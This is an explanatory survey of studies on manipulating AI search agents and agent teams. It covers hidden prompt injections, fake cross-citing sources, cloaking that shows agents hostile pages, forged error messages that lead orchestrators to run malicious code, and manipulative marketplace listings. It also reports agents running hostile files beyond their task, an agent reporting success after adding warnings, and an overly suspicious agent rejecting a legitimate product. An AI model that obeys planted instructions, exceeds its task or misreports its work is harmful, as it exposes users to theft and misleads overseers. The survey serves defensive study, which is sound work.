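Suppose a user asks an agent for an affordable coffee machine. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent turns the request into queries for an ordinary search engine. The engine returns a ranked list of perhaps ten results. Each has an address, a title, a short summary called a snippet and sometimes the text of the page. The model reads these, sends more queries if needed, and writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

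A seller can influence every step. They can move a page up the list by adapting it to the search engine, a long-standing practice called search engine optimisation (SEO). They also write the page's description, which often becomes the snippet, and its text, which goes directly into the model's context. A seller who runs several sites can fill several places in the list, so that separate sources appear to agree.

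A page has no effect unless the search engine returns it, and most of the experiments below skip this step by giving the page directly to the model. If a page appears for 5% of the relevant questions and changes 60% of the answers when it does, it changes only 3% of the answers overall. Still, *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a finding that AI search systems filter out the older ranking tricks but not text aimed at the model that writes the answer.

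Researchers at Google DeepMind gave a broader classification of these attacks in *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 paper. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* reports that they present it as the first systematic framework for such threats. According to Claw Times, the paper sorts hostile web content into six categories by the part of an agent's operation that it targets, including perception, reasoning, memory, action and coordination with other agents. For example, a hidden command targets perception, and a fake review targets reasoning.

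### Writing to be cited, biasing a recommendation, hiding a command

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing your own content so that an AI search engine shows it more prominently. Much of it is harmless, and adding true statistics may even help the reader. *SCI-Defense* (2026) summarises the 2024 study that introduced the term, in which adding citations, quotations or statistics to a source raised its visibility in AI answers by up to about 40%.

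Text that biases a recommendation is meant to make the model prefer a product regardless of its merits. The seller might invent test results, disparage a competitor or add a string of characters that happens to push the model towards the product's name. A page can also contain a hidden command to the model, which is called an indirect prompt injection. The command is often written so that people can't see it, for example in white text on a white background.

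There is no clear line between GEO and biasing. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, give the example of a shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones. Models tend to favour text that closely matches the user's question, so the claim helps the shop even if it is false. Traditional SEO also encourages sellers to match their wording to what people search for. A filter would have to determine whether the claim is true before classifying it as manipulation.

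*GEO-Bench* (2026) compared 15 methods of changing how a model ranks products. A language model judge could distinguish clean text from the output of every method that produced large ranking gains, but *GEO-Bench* still concludes that effective manipulation is hard to filter. One likely difficulty is that a strict filter would also remove many pages from honest sellers, who praise their products too.

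### Coffee machines and cameras

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave the open model Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. The researchers then added a string to its description, using an algorithm that replaced one token of the string at a time. The algorithm used the model's internals to choose replacements that made the answer more likely to begin with the ColdBrew Master. The string looked like gibberish, but after 100 rounds of this search the machine was the top recommendation.

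The researchers ran the model 200 times with and without the finished string. When the products stayed in the same order, the machine came first in most runs with the string. When the list was shuffled, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in most of the others. For a second machine, which already tended to rank second, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it when the list was shuffled. Shuffling the list during the search for a string produced much more reliable strings. So the method can work when the attacker doesn't know the order of the products, but the researchers still needed the model's weights and put the target product in the context every time.

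Nestaas and colleagues attacked commercial products whose internals they could not see. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own domain, hid commands in some of them, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the search service Perplexity for recommendations. When one camera's page contained a command, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as a comparable rival. Bing had recommended both cameras every time without the attack, so the attack's only effect was to remove the rival from some answers.

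When invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack. With a few sentences of hidden text added as an attack, it recommended them 59.4% of the time, slightly more often than the real cameras (57.9%).

The command could also be on someone else's page. In one test, a separate page contained a command for Bing to cite one invented newspaper and ignore the others. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for commands on the product's own page. In 80% of the successes, Bing did not mention the page that held the command, so a user who checked the links would not have found it.

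These tests favored the attacker, because most queries told the assistant to search the researchers' domain. To check whether this mattered, Nestaas and colleagues asked a general question about their own laboratory. They had put a footnote on its GitHub page claiming that no other source on their work was reliable, and both services repeated the claim. They reported the attacks to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protection, so the numbers are for versions of the products that no longer exist.

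### Why sellers can all end up worse off

If one seller gains from a hidden command, the others have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues tested this with four competing products, varying how many of their pages carried commands. A seller without a command could get more recommendations by adding one, no matter how many competitors already had one. But when all four pages had commands, each product was recommended less often than when none did.

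Competing sellers who can plant commands face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two camera sellers each appear in 60 of 100 answers when neither plants a command. If only one plants a command, it appears in 90 answers and its rival in 20. If both do, the model faces contradictory demands and often recommends nothing, and each seller appears in 30. Each seller appears in more answers if it plants a command, whatever its rival does, since 90 is more than 60 and 30 is more than 20. So both plant one, and each appears in half as many answers as it would if neither had.

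The loss is possible because the number of recommendations isn't fixed. In a list of ten search results, a place that one seller loses goes to another, but an assistant can decline to recommend anyone, as Claude 3 Opus often did when it encountered several attacks at once.

Whether there is a dilemma at all also depends on how the assistant reacts. In a similar test, Claude 3 Opus chose between plugins that fetch news for it. When several made manipulative claims, it went back to a neutral plugin that made none, or used no plugin. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so plugins still benefited from manipulation. A model that reliably penalised manipulation would remove the incentive, though a seller could then plant a crude command in a competitor's name to get that competitor penalised.

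### Fake agreement works better than hidden commands

By 2026, plain hidden commands had become much less effective in tests of this kind. Chen and colleagues ran 13 models as search agents on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced some of the real search results with hostile ones and counted an attack as successful when the final answer recommended the attacker's product.

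| What the attacker controls | Average success, 13 models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command in the page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts in the page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

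The successful attacks contain no instruction that a model could learn to ignore. An agent that compares sources is supposed to give weight to agreement between them, and it can't easily find out that one company owns all three sites. Adding different sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source did not.

The choice of model mattered most. Across all six attacks, the success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Prompting agents to check their sources reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. OpenClaw's standard harness helped two of the three models tested with it but made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to pages posing as institutions.

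Some of Claude's resistance may be general suspicion. In a smaller test where agents had to recommend software to install, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real product, in 8 of 10 cases with no attack present. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, accepting an invented skill in 17 of 18 cases when several fake sources vouched for it. A shopping agent that fails this way gives bad advice, but a coding agent may install the attacker's instructions.

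Like the earlier experiments, this one assumed that the hostile pages had already reached the top of the search results. Getting three sites there is harder than getting one, so the last rows of the table probably overstate the danger more than the others do.

### Cloaking

Cloaking means that a website sends different visitors different versions of the same page. Phishing sites have long used it to show security scanners something harmless. In *A Whole New World* (2025), Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, describes a site that does this to AI agents. The server looks for signs of automation, such as how the browser identifies itself, an address in a data centre or unnaturally regular mouse movements. It sends agents a page with hostile instructions but sends people the normal one, so a user who opens the page to check the agent's work sees nothing wrong.

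Zychlinski built one such site on an internal network. People saw software documentation, while agents saw a request to identify themselves with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The coding tool Cursor disclosed the key with each of the three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't report the number of attempts, so the test shows that the attack is possible with 2025 models but not how reliable it is.

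The evidence that sites can recognise agents is better. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, compared seven browsing agents with people who booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, detected only one of the seven. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) classified agents, ordinary crawlers and people with 100% accuracy, though on a test site and with six known agent frameworks.

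Both studies aim to help site owners control automated visitors, but an attacker can use the same signals. Zychlinski suggests that agents should vary their fingerprints to blend in with people. That would make cloaking harder, but site owners would also lose their means of keeping unwanted agents out.

### What scans of the web have found

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first looked for typical phrases, but most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it. Finally, people checked the results.

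Google found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they were simple and mostly looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media.

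*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 12,075 verified injections in 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and the injections followed 283 templates, so the number of people behind them is probably much closer to a few hundred than to 12,000.

Eight in a million is a poor estimate of an agent's risk, because agents don't pick pages at random. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found, in which attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings and then hid instructions there. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. An archive can also miss cloaked instructions, because it contains only what a site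 sends to a crawler.

Microsoft (2026) found companies adding instructions to website buttons that offer to summarise the page with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, and these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, including one security vendor. Role labels offer no protection here, because the text arrives as the user's own message. If the assistant saves the preference, it can affect answers weeks later. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours in its own Copilot.

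In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published twelve cases of web pages written to manipulate AI readers, along with one it had reported earlier. The earlier case was a page selling "military glasses" with fake comments and a fake discount, and it contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Another page had instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another had instructions to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

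Of the injections Unit 42 observed, 28.6% aimed only to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, 8.1% to promote malicious sites and 6.2% to make unauthorised payments. The share that tried to get past content moderation is 9.5% in the article's text but 5.5% in its chart. The higher figure is probably right, because the chart's shares add up to nearly 100% only with it. These percentages describe what the injections were meant to do. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an ad-checking system in actual use, and an instruction to delete a database has no effect if the agent can't access one.

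### How much of it an AI wrote

Nobody knows how much of the text on these pages was written by AI, and Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks give no estimates. Google's closest evidence is one elaborate injection that it thinks an automated SEO suite generated, but such a suite may fill in templates without using a language model. Microsoft traced the summary buttons to ready-made tools, including a free code package, which supply the wording to any company that installs them. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint also say that templates shared across several domains suggest organised tooling. Repeated wording is good evidence of a common origin, but a person may have written the original.

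The text of an injection rarely shows whether an AI wrote it, partly because many injections are only a sentence or two long and have little style to analyse. The code of Unit 42's advertising page neatly labels each layer of the attack. AI-written code often has such labels, but so does code written by careful programmers. Better evidence would be the source code of the tool that produced the page, the site's editing records or the logs of the agent that posted it. Researchers can sometimes get such records on a single platform, as with posts aimed at agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but they usually can't get them for the open web.

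Language models can write web pages that successfully manipulate AI readers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the hostile pages for Chen and colleagues, who then reviewed all 264 files by hand and removed signs that they came from the same generator. An attacker could do the same, or have a model do it, so an AI may have written a page even if it shows no such signs.

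## 2025: Attacks between agents that work as a team

In a team of agents, the one that reads a hostile web page may have no dangerous tools, but it reports to other agents that do. Lee and Tiwari found in 2024 that a self-copying prompt can reach agents that read nothing from outside the team. Studies from 2025 tested a simpler attack that doesn't require the prompt to copy itself. One agent passes on a hostile request as part of its normal work, and a better-equipped agent carries it out.

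### An orchestrator and its workers

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a spreadsheet that arrived by email. In a common design, the request goes to an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and hands each step to a specialised worker. One worker opens files, another browses the web, another writes code, and another runs it. Each worker reports back, and the orchestrator decides what to do next. If the file worker reports that the spreadsheet is in an outdated format, the orchestrator may have one worker write a conversion script and another run it.

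The workers that read outside content can't run code, and the worker that runs code doesn't read outside content, but outside content can still affect the team through the reports that pass between them. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between the data that workers return, such as the contents of a file, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. The orchestrator uses the metadata to choose the next step. If a file contains a sentence that reads like an error message, the worker may report it as one, and whoever wrote the file then influences what the whole team does.

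### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying weakness in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

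Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had its own permissions but also acted for the user, and it had no way to determine whose permissions to use for the file name it received.

An orchestrator is in a similar position. It is allowed to call the worker that runs code and should do so only for the user's purposes, but it may call that worker because of something a stranger wrote in a file.

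### A false error message

Triedman and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack. A user asks the team to show what is in a file. The orchestrator passes the request to the file worker, which finds a fake error message in the file. According to the message, access is denied, and the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file worker reports this to the orchestrator, which treats it as an obstacle to the user's request and tells the code worker to run the file. The file contains code that gives the attacker control of the machine.

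The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building such teams: AutoGen (with three ways of deciding which agent acts next), CrewAI and MetaGPT. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though the Gemini models did not work with CrewAI. The researchers ran each combination of framework, model, error message and user request ten times. Instead of running the hostile code, a modified code worker wrote a marker to a file, and the researchers counted each marker as a successful attack.

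| Team | Hostile web page | Hostile local file | Older injection texts | Direct request by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 67% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 70% | not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 77% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 3% | 0% | 50% |

These are averages across models, and those for the web page are only approximate. The plain mean of the paper's results for each model would be 76.5% for Round-Robin, not 58%. Individual results vary widely. With the hostile web page, Round-Robin on GPT-4o-mini ran the code every time, while MetaGPT on Gemini 1.5 Flash ran it 2% of the time.

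The difference a team makes is clearest with GPT-4o. When a user asked it directly to run this kind of code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never completed the request. In the web page attack, teams running on the same model completed it between 58% and 90% of the time.

One worker's refusal did not always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the worker that writes code refused to produce anything malicious. The file worker then wrote a hostile script itself, with a comment that nobody should run it, and the code worker ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. One team whose task had not been attacked described a harmless file, then explored the folder, found one of the hostile files and ran it.

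Variations of the attack succeeded less often. A page that contained both the false error and the code, with no separate download, worked in about a fifth of AutoGen runs. Stealing personal data from CrewAI took more steps than running a script. With GPT-4o in every role, the theft succeeded 27% of the time through a web page, compared with 62% for the script.

Triedman and colleagues present this as a new kind of attack, distinct from indirect prompt injection, because it targets how the agents coordinate. That may overstate the difference, since the hostile text still arrives in a file and a model still acts on it. One could equally call it a better-disguised indirect injection, because the false error presents the hostile step as part of the task, while the older texts they compared it with contain an explicit instruction to drop the task.

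It is also unclear how much the attack depends on a team. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that a failure inside a team does not by itself show that interaction between the agents caused it. They recommend removing the interaction and checking whether the failure remains. Triedman and colleagues compared their attack with harmless tasks, direct requests and older injections, but did not test it on a single agent that could both read files and run code. Such an agent might well have acted on the same error message.

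### A command from a user, a document or a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closer to the comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend. They gave 18 models a command to install malware in three ways: a user typed it, the agent found it in white text in a document, or one agent found it in a document and passed it to a second agent with terminal access. They used six versions of the command and ran each up to three times.

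The paper reports that 94.4% of models were vulnerable to the user, 83.3% to the document and 100% to the peer agent. A model counts as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in up to 18 runs, which makes the rates look higher and more alike than they are. If a model obeyed in only one run out of ten, and the runs were independent, it would still have an 85% chance of earning the label. Adding up the paper's detailed results gives a finer measure, the number of combinations of model and command version in which the malware ran:

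| Source of the command | Models that obeyed at least once | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Three models strictly fit the claim that models refuse a command and then obey it from a peer. Llama 4 never obeyed the user or the document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 never obeyed the document, but all three obeyed a peer. Two Claude models further support the claim because they obeyed a peer more often than a user or a document. Claude Sonnet 4 ran one of the six versions from a user, one from a document, and four from a peer. Claude Opus 4 ran two, one and five, respectively.

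The pattern also has exceptions. One version of the command worked on 15 models when the user sent it but on only nine when a peer agent did.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people, and they describe that trust as the only relevant difference between the tests. But the message also changed. The user's and document's versions surrounded the command with urgent demands, some written with numbers in place of letters, and such wording is itself a warning sign. The first agent removed these demands and passed on only the command. The second agent also had instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations. It may therefore have obeyed because the message looked ordinary or because obeying was its job, rather than because it trusted another agent. Sending the same bare command to the same agent from a user would separate these explanations.

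The distinction matters less for defence than for a theory of model behaviour, since a real attacker also benefits when the first agent removes suspicious wording from the message. But it does affect the remedy. Training models to distrust their peers would do little if the attack works because that wording never reaches the second agent.

In one follow-up test, attacks from a peer agent were less successful than attacks from a user or a document. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds, and tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Commands attached to the computer's address could still get through from a user or a document. When the request came from a peer, the second agent passed on only the address, and the attack failed. Attacks from a peer succeeded again on all three models with a file-search tool that has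 an option for running other programs. A tool's name and purpose therefore don't reliably show what an attacker can do with it, which is one reason for the architectural defences that limit what any message can trigger.

### What resistance costs in cooperation

An agent that refused every unusual request from other agents on its team would be hard to attack this way, but it would also be difficult to work with. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this trade-off in a simulated laboratory with seven agents running on OpenAI models from 2024. An attacker controlled one agent and used it to spread malicious instructions to the others.

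The researchers tested four defences. Two were versions of a general safety instruction. The other two, which they called vaccines, gave the agents false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. In the experiments, these defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions, and agents carried out fewer of them.

Peigné and colleagues report that the defences also tended to make the agents less able to collaborate. One plausible reason is that a wary agent may mistake a legitimate but unusual request for a hostile one.

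Small losses of this kind add up in a team. Suppose a defence makes agents refuse 2% of legitimate requests, and a task requires 20 handovers. If the refusals are independent, only about 67% of tasks (0.98²⁰) avoid a refusal. The same defence would make little difference to a single agent with no handovers. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes such trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field.

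### Google ADK: a pull request as the message

Agents can also work as a team without an orchestrator, by changing the same code. A programmer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, which others review before it becomes part of the project. Many projects have automation that reacts to each new pull request, for instance by running tests or asking an AI agent for a review. This automation may have passwords and permissions that the pull request's author lacks.

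In a 2026 case involving Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, a low-privilege agent could steer privileged automation through a pull request. As with Hardy's compiler, the automation had the authority, but the agent supplied the text that determined how the automation used it. The possibility of this attack is not evidence that anyone carried it out.

The case also shows that limiting each agent's own permissions is not enough. An agent that may only propose changes looks harmless in a list of permissions, but it can also trigger whatever the automation does in response. One remedy is to run the automation with no more authority than the pull request's author has, though a person must then start some useful jobs, such as publishing a release.

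### October 2026: many injections fail

In October 2026, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues reported tests in which many injections failed (*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*). They put three agents in an AutoGen group chat, all running on Llama 3 8B, a small open model that was then more than two years old. A fourth participant relayed a person's messages, which the agents treated like messages from one another.

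In one test, an agent was told to keep a secret, and the injections mostly failed to extract it. The agent revealed it once, but the two other agents did not repeat it. In the remaining tests, all agents had to follow a rule, such as avoiding a certain word or not using numbers, and the injections made them break it between 0% and 40% of the time. The researchers ran each test only three to five times, and the lowest rate above zero, 6.66%, probably represents a single violation.

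Qiao and colleagues also used Google's ADK to build a small hierarchy in which a root agent passed requests to agents below it. One of these held a secret key and another could read files. The attacker typed messages to the root agent to try to reach the agents below it.

| What the attacker did | Successes |
|---|---|
| Asked for the secret key, telling the agent to ignore confidentiality | 0 of 5 |
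| Repeated that request up to 15 times | 3 of 5 |
| Asked for a system file with account data | 0 of 5 |
| Asked for it and claimed it was harmless | 1 of 5 |
| Asked for a project's settings file | 2 of 5 |
| Asked for it and claimed it was harmless | 5 of 5 |

Persistence seems to have helped. A hostile agent gets similar opportunities in any long exchange, and an attack called agent session smuggling exploits them. The false assurance may have helped too, but five runs are too few to be sure. If it made no difference, a split at least as favourable to it as 5 against 2 would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

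Another test used no injection. Under Google's A2A protocol, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do. Qiao and colleagues copied the card of an agent that books flights, changed the copy, and had GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model choose between the two for 106 booking requests. When the names differed in length, the models chose the shorter one 96.7% of the time. They chose the card that repeated its description three times in 89.6% of cases, and when one description sounded positive and the other negative, they picked the positive one about 98% of the time. An attacker could therefore get an agent onto a team by writing an appealing card, and would then receive the user's request without tricking anybody into passing it on.

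### Why the results differ so much

Reported success rates vary partly because the papers count successes differently. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if an attack succeeded once in up to 18 runs, Triedman and colleagues reported the share of runs that succeeded, and Qiao and colleagues often had only five runs in total. Five runs without a success are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 45% of the time would fail all five about one time in twenty. Yang and colleagues, who examined 44 evaluations and benchmarks, list the need for comparable metrics among the field's open problems.

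The attacks also relied on different requests. Most of Qiao's injections were commands to break a rule in the agent's own instructions, so the conflict was obvious. A false error message doesn't conflict with anything the user has said, and the orchestrator can treat running the file as the way to finish the job.

The victim's instructions matter just as much. In a single-agent test by Qiao and colleagues, a hidden command on a web page changed the agent's behaviour in 90% of runs. With a rule about what not to do, the attack succeeded in 100% of runs. When the researchers added a step telling the agent how to respond, the rate fell to 4%. Two teams using the same model and tools could therefore get opposite results because of one sentence in the system prompt.

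The way a team is arranged affects its security in ways that nobody can yet predict. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks to teams that differed in their roles, connections and memories. On browser tasks, GPT-4o working alone completed 10% of the harmful requests. The rate fell to 5% with a planner and one worker, but rose to 38% with two specialised workers. A team built around an orchestrator completed 31%, and a team in which all agents talked to each other completed 7%. On coding tasks, the team with an orchestrator was instead the safest, at 17.5%, and the riskiest was a chain in which each agent saw only the previous agent's output, at 42.5%.

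A likely reason is that an agent can refuse a harmful plan only if it sees enough of the plan to recognise it. Hagag and colleagues consider this consistent with their results but say they cannot separate it from other differences between the tasks. They also found no simple link between security and usefulness. Across 13 designs, GPT-4o's success on legitimate browser tasks stayed between 81% and 98%, while harmful completions ranged from 3% to 38%. The fully connected team was among the safest on browser tasks and the worst of the three layouts at legitimate work, so the security tax appears in some cases, but a team can also be insecure without being more useful.

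The choice of model can matter more than how the team is arranged. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks under any arrangement, while Llama-70B went from 27% alone to 42% with two specialised workers. Most of the 2025 results come from models at least a generation older than GPT-5.4, so they probably overstate how often attacks succeed against current teams. But Hagag and colleagues tested a malicious user whose request was harmful from the start. They did not test a hostile peer or a false error message, where the team receives an innocent request and the harm enters later, through a worker's report.

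## 2025: Agents that trade with each other, and why competition may breed attacks

The agents in a team work for the same principal, so an agent that misleads a teammate is faulty or compromised. In a market, the buyer's agent and the seller's agent work for people who want different prices, and a seller may be happy with an agent that isn't fully truthful. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which both sides use agents, and tested how well the buyers' agents resist manipulation. Others have argued that competition between such agents could produce attacks even if nobody deliberately writes one.

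### How the marketplace works

Each customer in the simulation has an assistant agent, and each business has a service agent. The assistant searches for businesses, sees their names and descriptions, and can then message and pay them. The service agent answers questions and sends order proposals that list items, quantities and prices. A central server passes on the messages and handles the simulated payments.

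At the start, the assistant doesn't know what each restaurant charges or whether it has live music, and the restaurants don't know the customer's budget. The agents have to find out by asking. Bansal and colleagues generated all the data, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and home improvement contractors in the other.

They score each purchase by the customer's utility:

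U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of getting everything they asked for, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. V is twice the average price of the items, so if a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who wants flautas and live music gains $12 from a $10 order at a restaurant that has both. If the restaurant claims to have live music but doesn't, the customer loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases, and doesn't include the sellers' profits.

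Several models came close to the highest possible welfare when they started with the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they got more search results. With 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The models also strongly favoured the first business to make a proposal. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some tests. Even in the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

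### False awards, food scares and injections

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues changed a business's description in the search results, which the assistant saw before any conversation. They compared an honest description with five manipulative ones. One had claims of awards and certificates, one had invented reviews and customer numbers, and one had a warning about food poisoning at nearby competitors. The other two were prompt injections. The basic version was written as a system instruction to choose this business. The strong version was written as an emergency alert, with invented reports of closures and criminal investigations at the competitors.

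| Buyer's model | False credentials, reviews and scares | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost no effect | almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | little effect | little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | the strong version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | some increase in payments to the manipulator | all payments went to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20b | clear increase, from credentials and reviews | all payments went to the manipulator |
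| Qwen3-4b | clear increase, from credentials and reviews | all payments went to the manipulator |

The figure of all payments comes from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft Research's November 2025 blog post announcing the work. The paper says only that injections "often" had this effect. In a caption, the post also calls GPT-4.1 much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the paper groups both with the resistant models. A seventh model, Qwen3-14b, completed so few purchases that its results mean little.

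Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to these five texts, but they were all fairly blatant. Bansal and colleagues did not test fake agreement between separate sources, which worked far better than hidden commands in the search tests by Chen and colleagues.

### Haggling over coffee beans

People can think of only a limited number of manipulations. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent about 30,000. They gave it 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked for roughly a dozen bargaining strategies based on each. In one strategy, based on an article on neural networks, the buyer claims that the mathematics of its payment system prevents it from offering more than $3.

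Huang and colleagues tested the strategies in a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so both would gain at any price between $4 and $8. They had five turns to agree, and either could walk away. In this test the buyer was the manipulator, and it succeeded if the seller accepted less than $4 per bean.

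When two copies of GPT-5 negotiated 1,000 times without the strategies, neither side took a loss. When the buyer used them, the seller took a loss in 0.5% of negotiations if it was GPT-5, 0.2% if it was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% if it was Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues suspect the strategies worked because they were too strange to appear in safety training. They say the models resisted conventional tactics but give no loss rate for those tactics, so it's hard to tell how much the strangeness mattered. A buyer simply told to bargain hard might also sometimes get beans below cost.

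In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a second follow-up from 2026, newer models did badly as buyers even when the seller was not trying to manipulate them. The benchmark measures what share of the available gain the buyer gets. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $98 leaves the buyer with 5% of the gain. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all got shares at or near zero. Telling the models to get the best possible outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's share by 12 percentage points but barely helped GPT-4.1.

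Weak models are probably not the whole explanation. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, and it took nearly all of the gain even when the buyer was Gemini 3 Flash too. The seller also made the first offer in every task, which may have given it an advantage.

Buyers did about as badly with manipulative sellers as with ordinary ones. But the score cannot fall below zero, so it would not show if a seller talked a buyer into paying more than its limit.

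### How sales could select for manipulation

In these experiments, researchers either supplied the manipulation or asked a model to invent it. According to the selection argument, an economy of agents could produce attacks even if no one supplied or asked for them.

Suppose a seller's software writes many versions of a sales message, records which ones lead to sales, sends those more often and bases new versions on them. Some versions sell better because they describe the product better, and others because their wording happens to push the buyer's model towards a purchase, for instance by resembling an official notice. The software cannot distinguish between the two because it has only the sales figures.

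The same process can defeat safeguards. If buyers' agents filter out suspicious messages, the blocked versions sell nothing and the software drops them. The versions that get past the filter remain, and the seller may not know the filter exists. Nobody has chosen manipulation as a goal here, unlike in 2026, when researchers deliberately evolved instructions to spread between agents.

A small advantage is enough. Suppose the software sends 10,000 messages a week:

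| Version | Messages in week 1 | Share that sell | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest description | 9,800 | 5% | 490 |
| Crude command, blocked by the filter | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| False claim of official approval | 100 | 6% | 6 |

If the software divides the next week's messages in proportion to sales, the crude command disappears immediately. The ratio of false claims to honest descriptions grows by a factor of 6/5, or 1.2, each week, so after t weeks it is

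(100 / 9,800) × 1.2ᵗ

The false claim appears in about 6% of messages after ten weeks, 54% after 26 weeks, and 99% after a year, although it persuades just one more buyer in a hundred.

In reality, the advantage may change as more sellers use the same trick. But Nestaas and colleagues found that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by manipulating even though all end up worse off when all of them do it. The harm to sellers as a group would therefore not necessarily stop the trick from spreading.

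### Which premises have been tested

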